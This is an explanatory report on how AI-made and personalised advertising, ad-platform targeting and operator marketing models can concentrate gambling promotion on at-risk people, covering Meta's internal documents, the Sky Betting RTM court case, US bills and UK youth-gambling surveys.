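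The strongest evidence for personalisation comes from messages to existing customers. Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor sent WhatsApp adverts to 21,328 customers of an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products, whom they assigned at random to three groups (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?*, 2025). The first group got a video in which an AI copy of the brand's ambassador greeted them by name and suggested something based on their past purchases. The second got a personalised picture with text, and the third all got the same general video.

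The personalised video's click-through rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalised picture's and 6.5 points higher than the general video's. The second comparison is the better test of personalisation, because both groups received a video. The marketing team kept full control of the messages, and the AI only produced the videos. Each customer received one advert, so part of the gain may come from the surprise of hearing someone familiar say their name, which could wear off.

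These two results are compatible. The advertiser on Meta knew only users' age group or gender, while the retailer knew each customer's name and past purchases and messaged them in a private chat. A reminder about dishwashing liquid is useful to someone who has just run out, but slang used on the guess that young people like it may irritate them.

Findings on political and other persuasion are also mixed, according to the review in Meguellati and colleagues. Matz and colleagues found in four studies that ChatGPT's messages worked better when they fitted the reader's psychological profile. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 won roughly two-thirds of its debates with people when it had personal details about its opponent. But Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains over a well-written general message, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched professional campaigners but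 gained little from adapting to the reader. The benefit of personalisation depends partly on how good the general message is, and language models have made good general messages easy to get. A debate also lets the model answer objections, which a one-line advert cannot do.

In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) matched the AI's personality to the person making the advert rather than the person seeing it. They gave 1,258 people AI partners with randomly assigned personalities, set through written instructions to the model, and the teams made 7,266 adverts. The worst combination, an extraverted person with a conscientious AI, lowered the adverts' rated quality by 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread around their average).

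The pairing study used the same campaign on X as the one described above, so it isn't independent evidence about clicks. There, adverts with text rated one standard deviation better had a 7.0% higher click-through rate. Ju and Aral multiply this by 0.39 standard deviations to estimate that the right pairing would bring about 2.7% more clicks, which would raise a click-through rate of 0.153% to 0.157%. The estimate may be too high, because the 0.39 is for a combined score that includes the pictures, while the 7.0% is for text alone.

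### Would the results carry over to gambling?

The WhatsApp experiment is the closest to what a gambling operator does. An operator knows a customer's name, favourite team, usual stake, when they last lost and how long they have been away. That is far more than a shop knows from a few purchases, and more closely tied to the customer's next decision. If a reminder based on past purchases raises clicks on cleaning products, a reminder based on past bets could plausibly raise clicks on betting offers at least as much. But gambling messages usually come with a bonus, and a free £10 bet may attract people however the message is worded.

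An average effect could also hide the effect on people with gambling problems, which matters most. None of the experiments above measured how they respond. About 2.4% of British adults score 8 or more on the problem gambling questionnaire, so an experiment with 500 ordinary adults would include about 12 of them. If an advert doubled clicks among those 12 and had no effect on the others, the experiment would almost certainly miss it. Researchers would need to specifically recruit people with gambling problems, and an ethics board would have good reason to refuse a trial that tries to make them bet more. Operators can run tests on their own customers without publishing the results.

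### Why many cheap variants can matter more

An advertiser who can't predict which advert will work can make several, test them and keep the best. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, the paper behind the Instagram campaign, treats advert design partly as this kind of search.

Suppose an affiliate makes several adverts for the same offer, shows each one 100,000 times and keeps the one with the most clicks. The adverts' true click-through rates average 0.15%, as on X, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. If the rates follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the adverts have a true rate between 0.12% and 0.18%.

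The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred is 2.51 above. If the test were perfect, the best of ten adverts would therefore have an average rate of 0.15% + 1.54 × 0.03%, or about 0.196%, and the best of a hundred about 0.225%.

But luck also affects the number of clicks. An average advert gets 150 clicks in 100,000 showings, give or take about 12 (the square root of 150), which is an error of 0.012 percentage points in its click rate. The measured rates therefore vary more than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.012²), or about 0.032 points. Real differences make up 0.03² ÷ 0.032², or about 86%, of the variance in the measured rates. So, on average, only about 86% of the winner's apparent lead is real, and the rest is luck that won't last.

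With ten variants, the winner's measured lead is about 0.050 points (1.54 × 0.032), of which 0.043 are real. With a hundred variants, the measured lead is 0.081 points, of which 0.070 are real.

| Variants tested | Showings used in the test | Winner's measured rate | Winner's true rate | Gain over an average advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | not tested | 0.150% | none |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.200% | 0.193% | 29% |
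| 100 | 10 million | 0.231% | 0.220% | 46% |

The 29% gain from ten variants is about ten times the 2.7% that Ju and Aral estimate for the right personality pairing, and the affiliate can get it without personal data. The WhatsApp gain could be larger, but it can't be compared with these figures without the underlying click-through rate.

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten variants. Going from one advert to ten adds 0.043 points, while the next ninety add only 0.027 and need nine million more test showings. A hundred variants cost $1,500 to make at roughly $15 a clip, but testing them over ten million showings would cost about $113,000 at the average of $7.53 per click that Ju and Aral paid.

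That money still buys clicks during the test, but testing more variants delays the switch to the winner. An affiliate with ten variants switches after one million showings, while one with a hundred is still showing average adverts until ten million and catches up only after about 24 million in total. A small affiliate will never buy that many, so it does best with a moderate number of variants. Showing each of the hundred adverts only 10,000 times would keep the test at one million showings, but luck would then play a large part in which advert won. The winner's true rate would be about 0.196%, barely better than the 0.193% from ten variants.

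The result depends heavily on how much the adverts differ. If the standard deviation were 0.015 points instead of 0.03, the winner of ten would have a true rate of only 0.168% and the winner of a hundred 0.179%. AI-made adverts could easily differ this little, since Ju and Aral found that the text of AI-assisted adverts was more alike than the text written by human teams. Fifty versions that change only the name of the football club may be close to one advert. However, the adverts in the Instagram campaign differed more than the example assumes. Their standard deviations were about a quarter to a half of the average rate, according to INFORMS, compared with a fifth here, although some of that spread is luck.

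Advertising platforms can make the search for a winning advert cheaper, because their software starts favouring the adverts it predicts will do well before a test like this one would have finished. The software also selects who sees the winning advert, which matters as much for harm as the wording does.

A test that counts only clicks doesn't show why an advert gets them. If an affiliate asks a language model for a hundred versions and one promises a steady income, that version may well get the most clicks. The affiliate would then spend its whole budget on that version, even though no person had decided to make the promise.

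## How do advertising systems find the people most at risk?

An affiliate that tests a hundred adverts uses clicks to choose the wording. Advertising platforms also use clicks to choose who sees an advert, and operators use betting records to decide which customers get an offer. Both the platforms' and the operators' systems can concentrate on people with gambling problems, even if nobody at the platform or the operator wants that.

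### How a platform chooses the viewer

An advertiser first tells the platform what result it wants, such as clicks, new accounts or first deposits, and how much it will pay. The advertiser may also limit the audience by age or place.

When someone opens a feed with room for an advert, the platform's software estimates how likely they are to do what each advertiser wants. It bases this on what they have clicked, watched and bought, and on data from other companies. A betting site can supply such data through cookies (small files stored in a visitor's browser) or a pixel (code that reports the visit to an outside company). Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes a pixel on the website of Sky Betting and Gaming, a large British operator, that led to about 40 outside marketing cookies being stored without visitors' valid consent. The Information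 Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the company in September 2024 but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

The adverts then compete in an auction. In simplified form, the software multiplies the price an advertiser will pay for a result by the chance that this viewer will produce it. Suppose an online casino pays $50 for each new account, and three viewers have a 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5% chance of opening one. Showing each of them the advert is worth 5, 15 and 25 cents respectively to the casino. If a shoe shop will pay 10 cents to reach any of them, its advert goes to the viewer least likely to open a casino account, and the casino's goes to the other two. Real auctions also consider factors such as the advert's quality, but they still favour showing adverts to people who are likely to respond.

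Each result changes later predictions. If the third viewer opens an account, the software raises its predictions for that person and for people who behave similarly, so the casino will win more auctions to show them ads.

Advertising software can target people with a gambling disorder without identifying the disorder. It treats a person who clicks on casino adverts late at night and visits betting sites every day as a good prospect. EU law bars platforms from profiling minors to show them adverts, but a 30-year-old who chases losses produces the same data as any other keen customer.

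### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people see a betting advert and 3% of them are at risk of gambling harm. Five in a thousand of the people at risk respond, compared with one in a thousand of the others. The 3,000 people at risk produce 15 responses and the other 97,000 produce 97, so people at risk make up 15 of the 112 responders, or about 13%.

The advertiser then gives the platform its list of responders and asks for more people like them, a common option called a lookalike audience. If 13% of the new audience of 100,000 are again at risk, those people produce 67 responses and everyone else produces 87. People at risk now make up about 44% of responders.

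The general rule is simple if p is the share at risk in the audience, q is their share among responders and r is how many times as often they respond:

q ÷ (1 − q) = r × p ÷ (1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds by five, from 3:97 to 15:97 to 75:97. A third round would bring the share to 79%. The advertiser may see only a 37% rise in the response rate between the first campaign and the second, which looks like good marketing.

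The 3% is close to the 2.4% rate of problem gambling among British adults. The result depends heavily on the five, which is an assumption. The example also assumes that the platform copies the responders perfectly. The table shows what happens when these assumptions are relaxed one at a time.

| Assumption | At risk among first responders | At risk among second responders |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk respond five times as often, and the new audience matches the responders | 13% | 44% |
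| Only half of the new audience matches the responders, and the rest are ordinary viewers | 13% | 31% |
| People at risk respond twice as often | 6% | 11% |
| People at risk respond as often as anyone else | 3% | 3% |

A small, narrow campaign can also concentrate on people at risk more easily than one that tries to reach everybody. A region of one million people has 30,000 at risk, enough to make up 13% of an audience of about 224,000, but they would be a smaller share of any larger audience. Rival operators bidding for the same people would push up the price of advertising to them, and an operator could ask the platform to leave out customers who have self-excluded.

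If an advertiser asks for people who will deposit a lot, rather than people who will click, the software looks for heavy spenders. People who gamble harmfully spend far more than others, so the auction could favour them by more than five to one.

### What Meta's internal documents show

The best public evidence on how a platform handles illegal casino adverts comes from internal Meta documents, which Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in a November 2025 article republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal online casinos, fake shops, investment frauds and banned medical products. The figure is not broken down by category, so the casinos' share is unknown.

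According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match adverts to a user's interests. This is the feedback step described above, so someone who has already fallen for a fake casino advert will probably be shown more.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win an ad auction, which Meta called "penalty bids". Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

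This policy probably reduces the number of people who see a suspect's adverts, but those who still see them may be the most at risk. Suppose the casino in the earlier auction is a suspect and the platform halves the value of its bids. Its bids for the three viewers fall to 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5 cents. The shoe shop now wins the first two viewers, but the casino still wins the one most likely to sign up, whereas a ban would protect all three. This is an inference, because the documents don't show whether Meta's penalty is a flat reduction like this.

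Meta gave large advertisers a lot of leeway. It would block a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Reuters checked five accounts that a Meta employee had named in an internal report on the "Scammiest Scammer" of the week. Two were still live more than six months later, and one was running adverts for unlicensed online casinos. Meta removed both after Reuters pointed them out.

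Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's work. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said Meta later found the true figure was lower. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The estimate may well have been too high, but Meta declined to give the corrected number.

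Meta could reduce these adverts when it put staff on the problem. In 2024 it calculated that 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

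### How operators target their own customers

Gambling operators don't need an ad auction to reach people who already have an account, and they depend heavily on a few of these customers. A House of Lords report cited in WARC's *Gambling ads under data targeting scrutiny* found that 60% of the industry's profits come from 5% of its users.

Many operators run VIP schemes that give selected customers bonuses, gifts or a personal account manager. A scheme that selects people by how much they spend will include both wealthy people who can afford it and people who are losing control. Their betting records may look much the same, so the operator may not be able to tell them apart without also checking their income.

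The most detailed public account of such targeting comes from a lawsuit against Sky Betting and Gaming by a recovering gambler, known in court as RTM, who lost £46,000. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that the company sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018. The company began sending him direct marketing on 28 July 2017, so he received an average of more than two and a half emails a day. They offered free bets and prizes, and some included how much he could have won.

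The company kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer and used them in propensity models, which predict what a customer is likely to do. One model estimated whether a person who bet before matches would also bet during them. Another estimated whether a bingo player would try side games, and a third flagged unusually active customers so that the company could improve their offers. The company then used customers' responses to each campaign in its later marketing, which the trial judge called "something of a continuous feedback loop".

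Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the company's own witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk. The company had a system to stop marketing to people in trouble, but its financial triggers were too high for RTM, a man of modest means, to reach even when he was spending everything he had. The company's models labelled him high-value, and when he stopped betting, the company wanted to "win back" his business.

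The emails may not have caused all of his losses, since he already had a gambling problem. The Guardian reports that he often deposited money as a direct result of them, but we can't tell from one man's history what he would have lost without them. Trials in which bettors opt out of direct marketing, covered in the next section, are a better test.

Self-exclusion should be the easiest signal to act on, because the customer has asked for the marketing to stop. Yet in November 2021 the same company emailed an offer of 100 free spins to 41,395 self-excluded customers and 249,159 people who had unsubscribed. The Gambling Commission fined it £1.17m, or about £4 for each person who should not have received the email (*£1.17m fine for marketing to vulnerable consumers*, 2022).

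### The Sky Betting case in the courts

In January 2025 the High Court agreed with RTM that the company had used his data without valid consent. He had clicked the consent boxes, but Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. She also pointed out that operators can let customers gamble without marketing to them.

The Court of Appeal overturned the decision in April 2026. Under its judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the test for consent is objective. The company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, typically ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and his vulnerability is irrelevant to consent.

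Lord Justice Warby found that the wording of the legislation, earlier cases, official guidance and the need for legal certainty all supported an objective test of consent. A business can check whether a customer ticked a clear box, but it can't examine how well each customer's mind was working at the time. He also thought that if gambling regulation leaves a gap, Parliament should fill it. These are strong points about consent as a legal concept, but they don't solve the practical problem that a person who craves the next free bet will tick the box.

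The court also corrected the trial judge's account of how the company used data. The company used cookie data to personalise adverts on social media and other websites, but there was no evidence that it used this data for the emails. It built its customer profiles mainly from betting transactions, so stricter cookie rules would have done little about the emails.

RTM's claims that the company processed his data unfairly are still unresolved. Warby suggested that processing might be unfair if a company knew, or should have known, that a customer's ability to choose was compromised. The company's lawyers accepted at trial that an operator can't rely on its "legitimate interests" (a legal basis that doesn't need consent) to market to a problem gambler if it has grounds to know about the problem.

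What an operator knows therefore matters, which could discourage it from looking for harm, because an operator with a good detection model will have more knowledge to answer for than one that never checks. The words "should have known" reduce that incentive if courts interpret them broadly. In a separate case over the suicide of Luke Ashton, a gambling customer, *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports a ruling that narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder.

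On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on part of his case against Sky Betting (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). One issue in the appeal is whether consent has a subjective element after all.

### Which of these systems use generative AI?

Sky Betting's models date from 2017 to 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. They predicted behaviour and sorted customers into groups, much as ad delivery software does.

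Recent reports often use the word "AI" for both predictive and generative systems. In *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*, Nishar (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the American sportsbook DraftKings uses AI to target promotions at customers it expects to lose their bets and take up an offer. Choosing those customers is a prediction task, which doesn't require a generative system.

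After a New York Times investigation of DraftKings, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question the company and survey how licensed sportsbooks use AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). A proposed class action in Boston concerns the same practice (ReadWrite, 2026, *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit*). Maine's regulators are monitoring the company, which denies wrongdoing (ReadWrite, 2026, *DraftKings AI*).

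Most documented uses of generative AI in gambling promotion involve making adverts, such as Kalshi's video and the fake celebrity endorsements. The personalised WhatsApp videos that raised clicks came from a retailer of eco-friendly products. Gambling operators will probably combine the two kinds of model, using one to choose the customer and the moment and the other to write the message.

How much generative AI would add is uncertain. Sky Betting could already use ordinary templates to remind a customer of a win he had narrowly missed. A language model could vary the message each time, refer to last night's match and answer the customer's replies. But without generative AI, operators' software could still pick out the same people and send them a standard offer.

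### American proposals to bar AI from tailoring offers

The SAFE Bet Act, a federal bill that Representative Paul Tonko introduced in 2025, would set minimum standards for sports betting in every state that allows it. According to the *SAFE Bet fact sheet* (2025) from Tonko's office, the bill would ban using AI to track players' gambling habits and offer them individualised promotions. It would also ban using AI to create products such as microbets (bets on small events within a match). The bill has not become law, but Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal are still pushing for it.

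An Illinois bill, SB 2398, contains similar bans. According to *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it would cover offers aimed at groups of bettors as well as individuals. Without that provision, an operator could send the same offer to "customers who lost heavily this week" and say it hadn't personalised anything.

New York's Gaming Commission went further in October 2026, proposing rules for every gambling licensee in the state. The rules would bar the use of AI to tailor offers and make sportsbooks flag bettors who appear to be at risk (Tupikova, 2026, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*). A leading advocate of tighter rules called the proposals "nothing more" than "the appearance of reform" (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*).

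The wording of these bans matters because operators can use the same data to exploit people or protect them. If a model detects that a customer has deposited four times in a night, the operator could offer a bonus or call to check on them. The Illinois bill lists AI tracking of a person's betting as a prohibited practice in its own right, so it might stop operators from using AI to detect harm, unless the full text has an exception. New York's approach makes more sense because it restricts what operators may do with their predictions and requires them to look for people in trouble.

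A ban that applies only to AI is also easy to avoid. An operator could use a spreadsheet filter to send a free bet to everyone who lost more than $200 this week and hasn't logged in for three days. This would reach many of the same people that an AI system would. A rule against basing offers on a customer's losses, whatever software is used, would be harder to avoid.

The SAFE Bet Act includes some protections that don't depend on the technology. Operators could accept no more than five deposits from a customer in 24 hours, and would have to check that customers could afford to bet more than $1,000 in a day or $10,000 in 30 days. But a person who stakes $700 a day from Friday to Sunday can lose a $2,000 pay cheque without triggering the check. Sky Betting's safeguards failed RTM because the company had also set them too high for someone on an ordinary income.

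## How much gambling advertising do young people see, and does it make them gamble?

Software that finds the people most likely to respond to gambling adverts does harm only if the adverts change their behaviour. Large surveys measure how much gambling promotion young people see and how many of them gamble, but they can't show that one causes the other. The few studies that can test whether adverts cause gambling mostly followed adults.

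### What British pupils report

The Gambling Commission published its latest survey of young people on 12 November 2026. Between January and June, 3,867 pupils aged 11 to 17 at schools in England, Scotland and Wales filled in an online questionnaire in class for the research company Ipsos. *Fewer British Teenagers Are Gambling With Their Own Money, UKGC Survey Finds* (Mullan, 2026) reports that 89% remembered seeing or hearing gambling adverts or promotions in the past year. At least once a week, 55% saw them on social media, 53% on streaming or video platforms, 52% on television and 51% in apps. Gambling.com, the affiliate that published the article, placed a link to bookmakers' welcome offers in the middle of it.

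Far fewer pupils gamble. In the past year, 26% had spent their own money on it, mostly on things that are legal at their age. The most common were arcade machines such as penny pushers and claw grabbers (19%) and bets with friends or family (11%). Only 5% had spent money on age-restricted gambling. Online, 7% had gambled, including 3% on a betting site and 3% on a casino site. Of those who gambled online, 29% used a parent's account with permission and 8% used one without. Companies rarely advertise claw machines on social media, so advertising can't explain much of the 26%.

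In 2022, 31% of the young people surveyed had spent their own money on gambling, but that sample left out Year 12 pupils and independent schools, so the Gambling Commission's 2025 survey is a closer comparison.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent their own money on gambling in the past year | 30% | 26% |
| Had any experience of gambling | 59% | 55% |
| Saw gambling promotion weekly on social media | 49% | 55% |
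| Saw it weekly on streaming or video platforms | 46% | 53% |
| Saw it weekly in apps | 47% | 51% |
| Counted as at risk | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Counted as experiencing problem gambling | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The fall in gambling is statistically significant. *Fact or fantasy?* (Bjoerck, 2026) reports that the share of pupils who had not gambled rose from 69.6% to 74%. It describes these pupils as never having gambled, but 55% of pupils have some experience of gambling, so the figure must refer to those who spent none of their own money on it in the past year. Part of the fall reverses a rise from 27% to 30% the year before, which the gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, attributed mainly to unregulated betting.

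The problem gambling figure is much less certain. In 2026 it represents about 35 pupils, and chance could move it by roughly 0.3 percentage points either way, so the drop from 1.2% may not be real. The Gambling Commission's *Young People and Gambling 2024* (2024) reported that the same measure rose from 0.7% in 2023 to 1.5% in 2024.

Averages over all pupils also hide large differences. In the 2025 survey, 53% of boys saw gambling adverts weekly on YouTube, compared with 31% of girls (SBC News, 2025). In Wales, more than one in five boys aged 15 and 16 had spent their own money on gambling in the previous seven days, a significant increase (Public Health Wales, *More than one in five year 11 boys in Wales report gambling*, 2026). This doesn't conflict with the British survey, which covers both sexes, a wider age range and a whole year, because gambling could be falling among pupils as a whole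 while rising among older boys.

The polling company YouGov asked similar questions for GambleAware's *Children and Young People Marketing* (2025), which covers 1,645 people aged 11 to 17. In the past month, 66% had come across gambling marketing, and 64% said gambling content was hard to avoid. The adverts make gambling feel harmless, according to 61%, and 55% said they give too little warning of the risks. These last two figures measure opinions about the adverts, not whether anyone gambled because of them.

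Influencer advertising is harder to measure because pupils may not recognise a paid post. In the 2026 survey, 15% of pupils followed gambling-related content, and 38% of those, or about 6% of all pupils, said that influencers they follow had advertised it to them. Yet Decision Marketing's *Influencers risk turning UK into nation of child gamblers*, which covers research for GambleAware, reports that 87% of children had come across gambling content online and a quarter felt tempted to gamble. Much of the gap probably arises because feeds show many videos from accounts the user doesn't follow.

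### Can researchers trust the answers?

The answers about influence have drawn the most criticism. In 2026, 10% of the pupils who had seen gambling adverts said the adverts had prompted them to spend money on gambling when they hadn't planned to. In 2025 the figure was 7%, which is about 5% of all pupils, or some 200,000 children. Dan Waugh, a partner at the consultancy Regulus Partners, noticed that most of the pupils who gave this answer in 2025 also reported spending nothing on gambling. According to *Regulation by vibes* (Longley, 2026), the Commission defended the figure as a measure of what children felt when the trade magazine iGB asked about the discrepancy. The Commission's 2026 report notes that some of the pupils who said adverts had prompted them to spend reported no gambling elsewhere in the survey.

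The Commission's defence considerably weakens the figure, because people had quoted it as a count of children who spent money. If more than half of that 5% spent nothing, fewer than 2.5% of pupils both blamed an advert and reported any spending, which is fewer than one in twelve of the 30% who gambled with their own money that year. Some pupils may have blamed an advert but reported no spending because they were thinking of a bet made more than a year ago or with a parent's money, or because they counted loot boxes as gambling (22% of pupils in the 2026 survey had opened loot boxes or similar surprise boxes with their own money).

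Waugh also examined the raw data from the 2023 survey. In *Supplementary Written Evidence from Dan Waugh, Partner at Regulus Partners (GAM0012)*, sent to a House of Lords committee in June 2026, he shows that the estimate of 80,000 children harmed by gambling rested on 25 pupils. One of them claimed that in a single week they had played in a licensed casino and a licensed bingo club, used fruit machines in pubs and betting shops, bet on esports, and bought three kinds of lottery product, among other things. Three more gave similarly implausible answers. Waugh used to work for the casino and bingo company Rank, and his firm advises on the gambling market. But he was also the founding chair of a charity that tries to prevent gambling harm among the young, and anyone with access to the data can check his count.

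The problem gambling figure is much more vulnerable to joke answers than the advertising exposure figures, because a few false answers can badly distort a rare result while barely changing a common one. If one pupil in 200 ticked every box for fun, the 2026 survey would contain about 19 of them, which is more than half of the 35 pupils counted as experiencing problem gambling. Those 19 would change the share of pupils who recalled adverts, 89%, by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

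People also dispute what the problem gambling questionnaire measures in children. A child scores one point for playing cards for pocket money and another for arguing with friends over the game, on a scale where four points count as problem gambling. SBC News points out that NHS surveys using adult questionnaires find almost no problem gambling among people aged 16 to 19. But the NHS uses interviewers, which lowers the scores. Counting milder warning signs is also reasonable for a 12-year-old, who can't lose a salary or a house. The children's figure is misleading when people quote it as if it meant the same as the adults' one.

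### What TikTok shows a minor's account

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run invented accounts and record what a platform shows them, which avoids relying on memory. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran one on TikTok for ten days with three pairs of accounts. The accounts in each pair had the same interests, gender and location, but one was presented as a minor's and the other as an adult's, so any consistent difference between their feeds should come from age.

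The audit collected 7,095 videos, or about 118 per account per day. AI models that can interpret video images as well as text then sorted the videos, and they classified 1,346 (19%) as containing advertising. Solarova and colleagues separated three kinds:

- formal adverts, which an advertiser pays TikTok to show
- disclosed adverts, which are influencer or brand posts with a label
- undisclosed adverts, which are the same kind of post without the label that TikTok requires

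They then checked whether each advert's subject matched the interests they had given the account, since a strong match suggests profiling.

TikTok's formal adverts appeared to comply with the ban on profiling minors in the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok showed minors fewer of these adverts than adults, with no sign that it matched them to the minors' interests. But influencer and brand posts matched minors' interests 5 to 8 times more strongly than formal adverts matched adults' interests, and the match was strongest for undisclosed posts. These multiples measure how closely the adverts followed each account's interests, not how many adverts minors saw.

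TikTok recommends an influencer's post to people who watch similar videos, as it does with any other video. The EU's ban on targeted advertising to children doesn't apply because the brand pays the influencer and doesn't pay TikTok. So a 14-year-old who watches a lot of football clips could be shown betting content from a football influencer.

Young people may also find such posts harder to resist. According to research reviewed by Solarova and colleagues, adolescents can usually tell that an advert is selling something but often miss that it is trying to change their attitudes. Many also feel a one-sided friendship with an influencer, and disclosure labels do little to make them more sceptical. Only 20% of influencers in the EU systematically disclose commercial posts.

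The audit's 1,346 adverts all came from six accounts on one platform, so one unusual feed could change the averages a lot. Solarova and colleagues studied advertising in general, so their results don't measure how often TikTok shows betting posts to minors. Real minors may get less protection than the audit's invented ones, because a child who signs up with a false birth date is registered as an adult.

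### Why exposure surveys can't establish cause

Pupils who see a lot of gambling adverts may gamble more, but several things besides the adverts could explain that. Advertising software shows betting adverts to people who already act like bettors. People who gamble are also more likely to notice and remember gambling adverts. And some children grow up around gambling. In the 2026 survey, 73% of the pupils who had any experience of gambling had gambled with a parent, carer or guardian. Homes where adults bet on football probably have more televised sport, betting apps and betting adverts.

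An invented example shows how strong a misleading link between adverts and gambling can be. Suppose half of 1,000 pupils are football fans. Of the fans, 80% see gambling adverts every week and 40% gamble. Of the others, 30% see adverts every week and 12% gamble. Suppose also that adverts have no effect, so within each group, pupils who see them are just as likely to gamble as pupils who don't.

| | Pupils | Gamble | Share who gamble |
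|---|---|---|---|
| See adverts weekly | 550 | 178 | 32% |
| Don't see adverts weekly | 450 | 82 | 18% |

Of these pupils, 55% see adverts weekly and 26% gamble, matching the real survey's figures for social media. Those who see the adverts are almost twice as likely to gamble as those who don't, even though the adverts have no effect. A researcher who asked about football could correct for it, but the questionnaire will always leave something out.

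More detailed surveys have the same problem. ADPH (2026), which represents public health directors in Britain, says in a policy statement that advertising and gambling have a dose-response relationship, meaning that more exposure to advertising leads to more gambling. In medicine that pattern is a good sign of cause, but in the example above it would appear even if adverts had no effect, because the keenest fans would see the most adverts and also gamble the most. Social Finance's *Young people and gambling related influencer content* (2025) reports "clear and negative effects" from a study with gambling charities and two universities, and links early exposure to later gambling problems. Early exposure could cause those problems, or the home a child grew up in could explain both.

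Comparing one year with another doesn't show whether adverts make children gamble either. Between 2025 and 2026, weekly exposure to gambling adverts rose on social media, on video platforms and in apps, while gambling fell. This is weak evidence that adverts put children off gambling, and a year in which both rose would be equally weak evidence that adverts encourage it.

### Studies that come closer to testing cause

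A stronger test compares people who would have behaved the same way had they seen the same adverts. The 2022 football World Cup happened to allow such a test in Britain, where the BBC and ITV shared the live matches. The BBC carries no adverts, while ITV showed gambling adverts around its matches. Ellen McGrane and colleagues at the University of Sheffield found that men aged 18 to 45 in England bet on football 16% to 24% more often during ITV's matches than during the BBC's.

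Viewers don't decide which channel shows each match, so the difference can't come from gamblers choosing to watch adverts. But it could come from the matches, if ITV happened to show the ones that attract more betting. The result covers only men, during one month of unusually intense football. Some of the extra bets may have replaced bets the men would have placed later.

A randomised trial removes the doubt about how well the groups match, because chance decides who gets the marketing. Researchers including Philip Newall of the University of Bristol ran one with 227 Australians who had sports or race betting accounts. They asked one group to opt out of direct messages from betting companies, such as emails, texts and app notifications, while the other group kept receiving them. The people who opted out placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms than the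 other group.

These are large effects for a change that takes a few minutes, and the trial is the best available evidence on the kind of marketing that Sky Betting sent to RTM. But it had only 227 participants, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger than the estimates. Participants also knew which group they were in. Opting out of betting messages may itself have prompted some people to cut down, and some may have reported less betting to please the researchers. The size of the gap in harms suggests that the messages most affect people who are already losing more than they can afford, but a larger trial would be needed to confirm this.

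Reviews of the wider research mostly agree on the direction of the effect. In 2023, McGrane and colleagues combined the conclusions of eight earlier reviews and found consistent evidence that exposure to gambling advertising is associated with more positive attitudes to gambling, stronger intentions to gamble and more gambling. However, many of the underlying studies were surveys, which have the weaknesses described above. The Swedish researcher Per Binde reviewed the older literature in 2014 and thought that advertising probably adds to problem gambling, but only modestly compared with other influences. His view is compatible with the newer results, because messages could make existing bettors spend much more while only slightly raising the number of people with a gambling problem.

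Experiments on children are rarer because researchers can't ethically test whether an advert makes a 13-year-old bet, though they can test whether children like it. Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Advertising Debate* (2024) records a member of the House of Lords citing an experiment by Rossi and Nairn at the University of Bristol, in which 650 people saw 24 gambling adverts alongside adverts for other things. The gambling adverts appealed significantly more to children and young people than to adults. This supports rules about the content of adverts, but it doesn't show that liking an advert at 14 leads someone to open a betting account at 18. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same children for several years and record which adverts they saw.

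### Do adverts only move customers between brands?

Gambling companies argue that adverts mostly persuade people who already bet to switch companies. If so, an advertising ban would change which companies people bet with but leave the total amount of gambling about the same. This is plausible in a country like Britain, where most adults know about betting and a regular bettor may hold accounts with several bookmakers. Welcome offers are also a good way to win customers from rivals.

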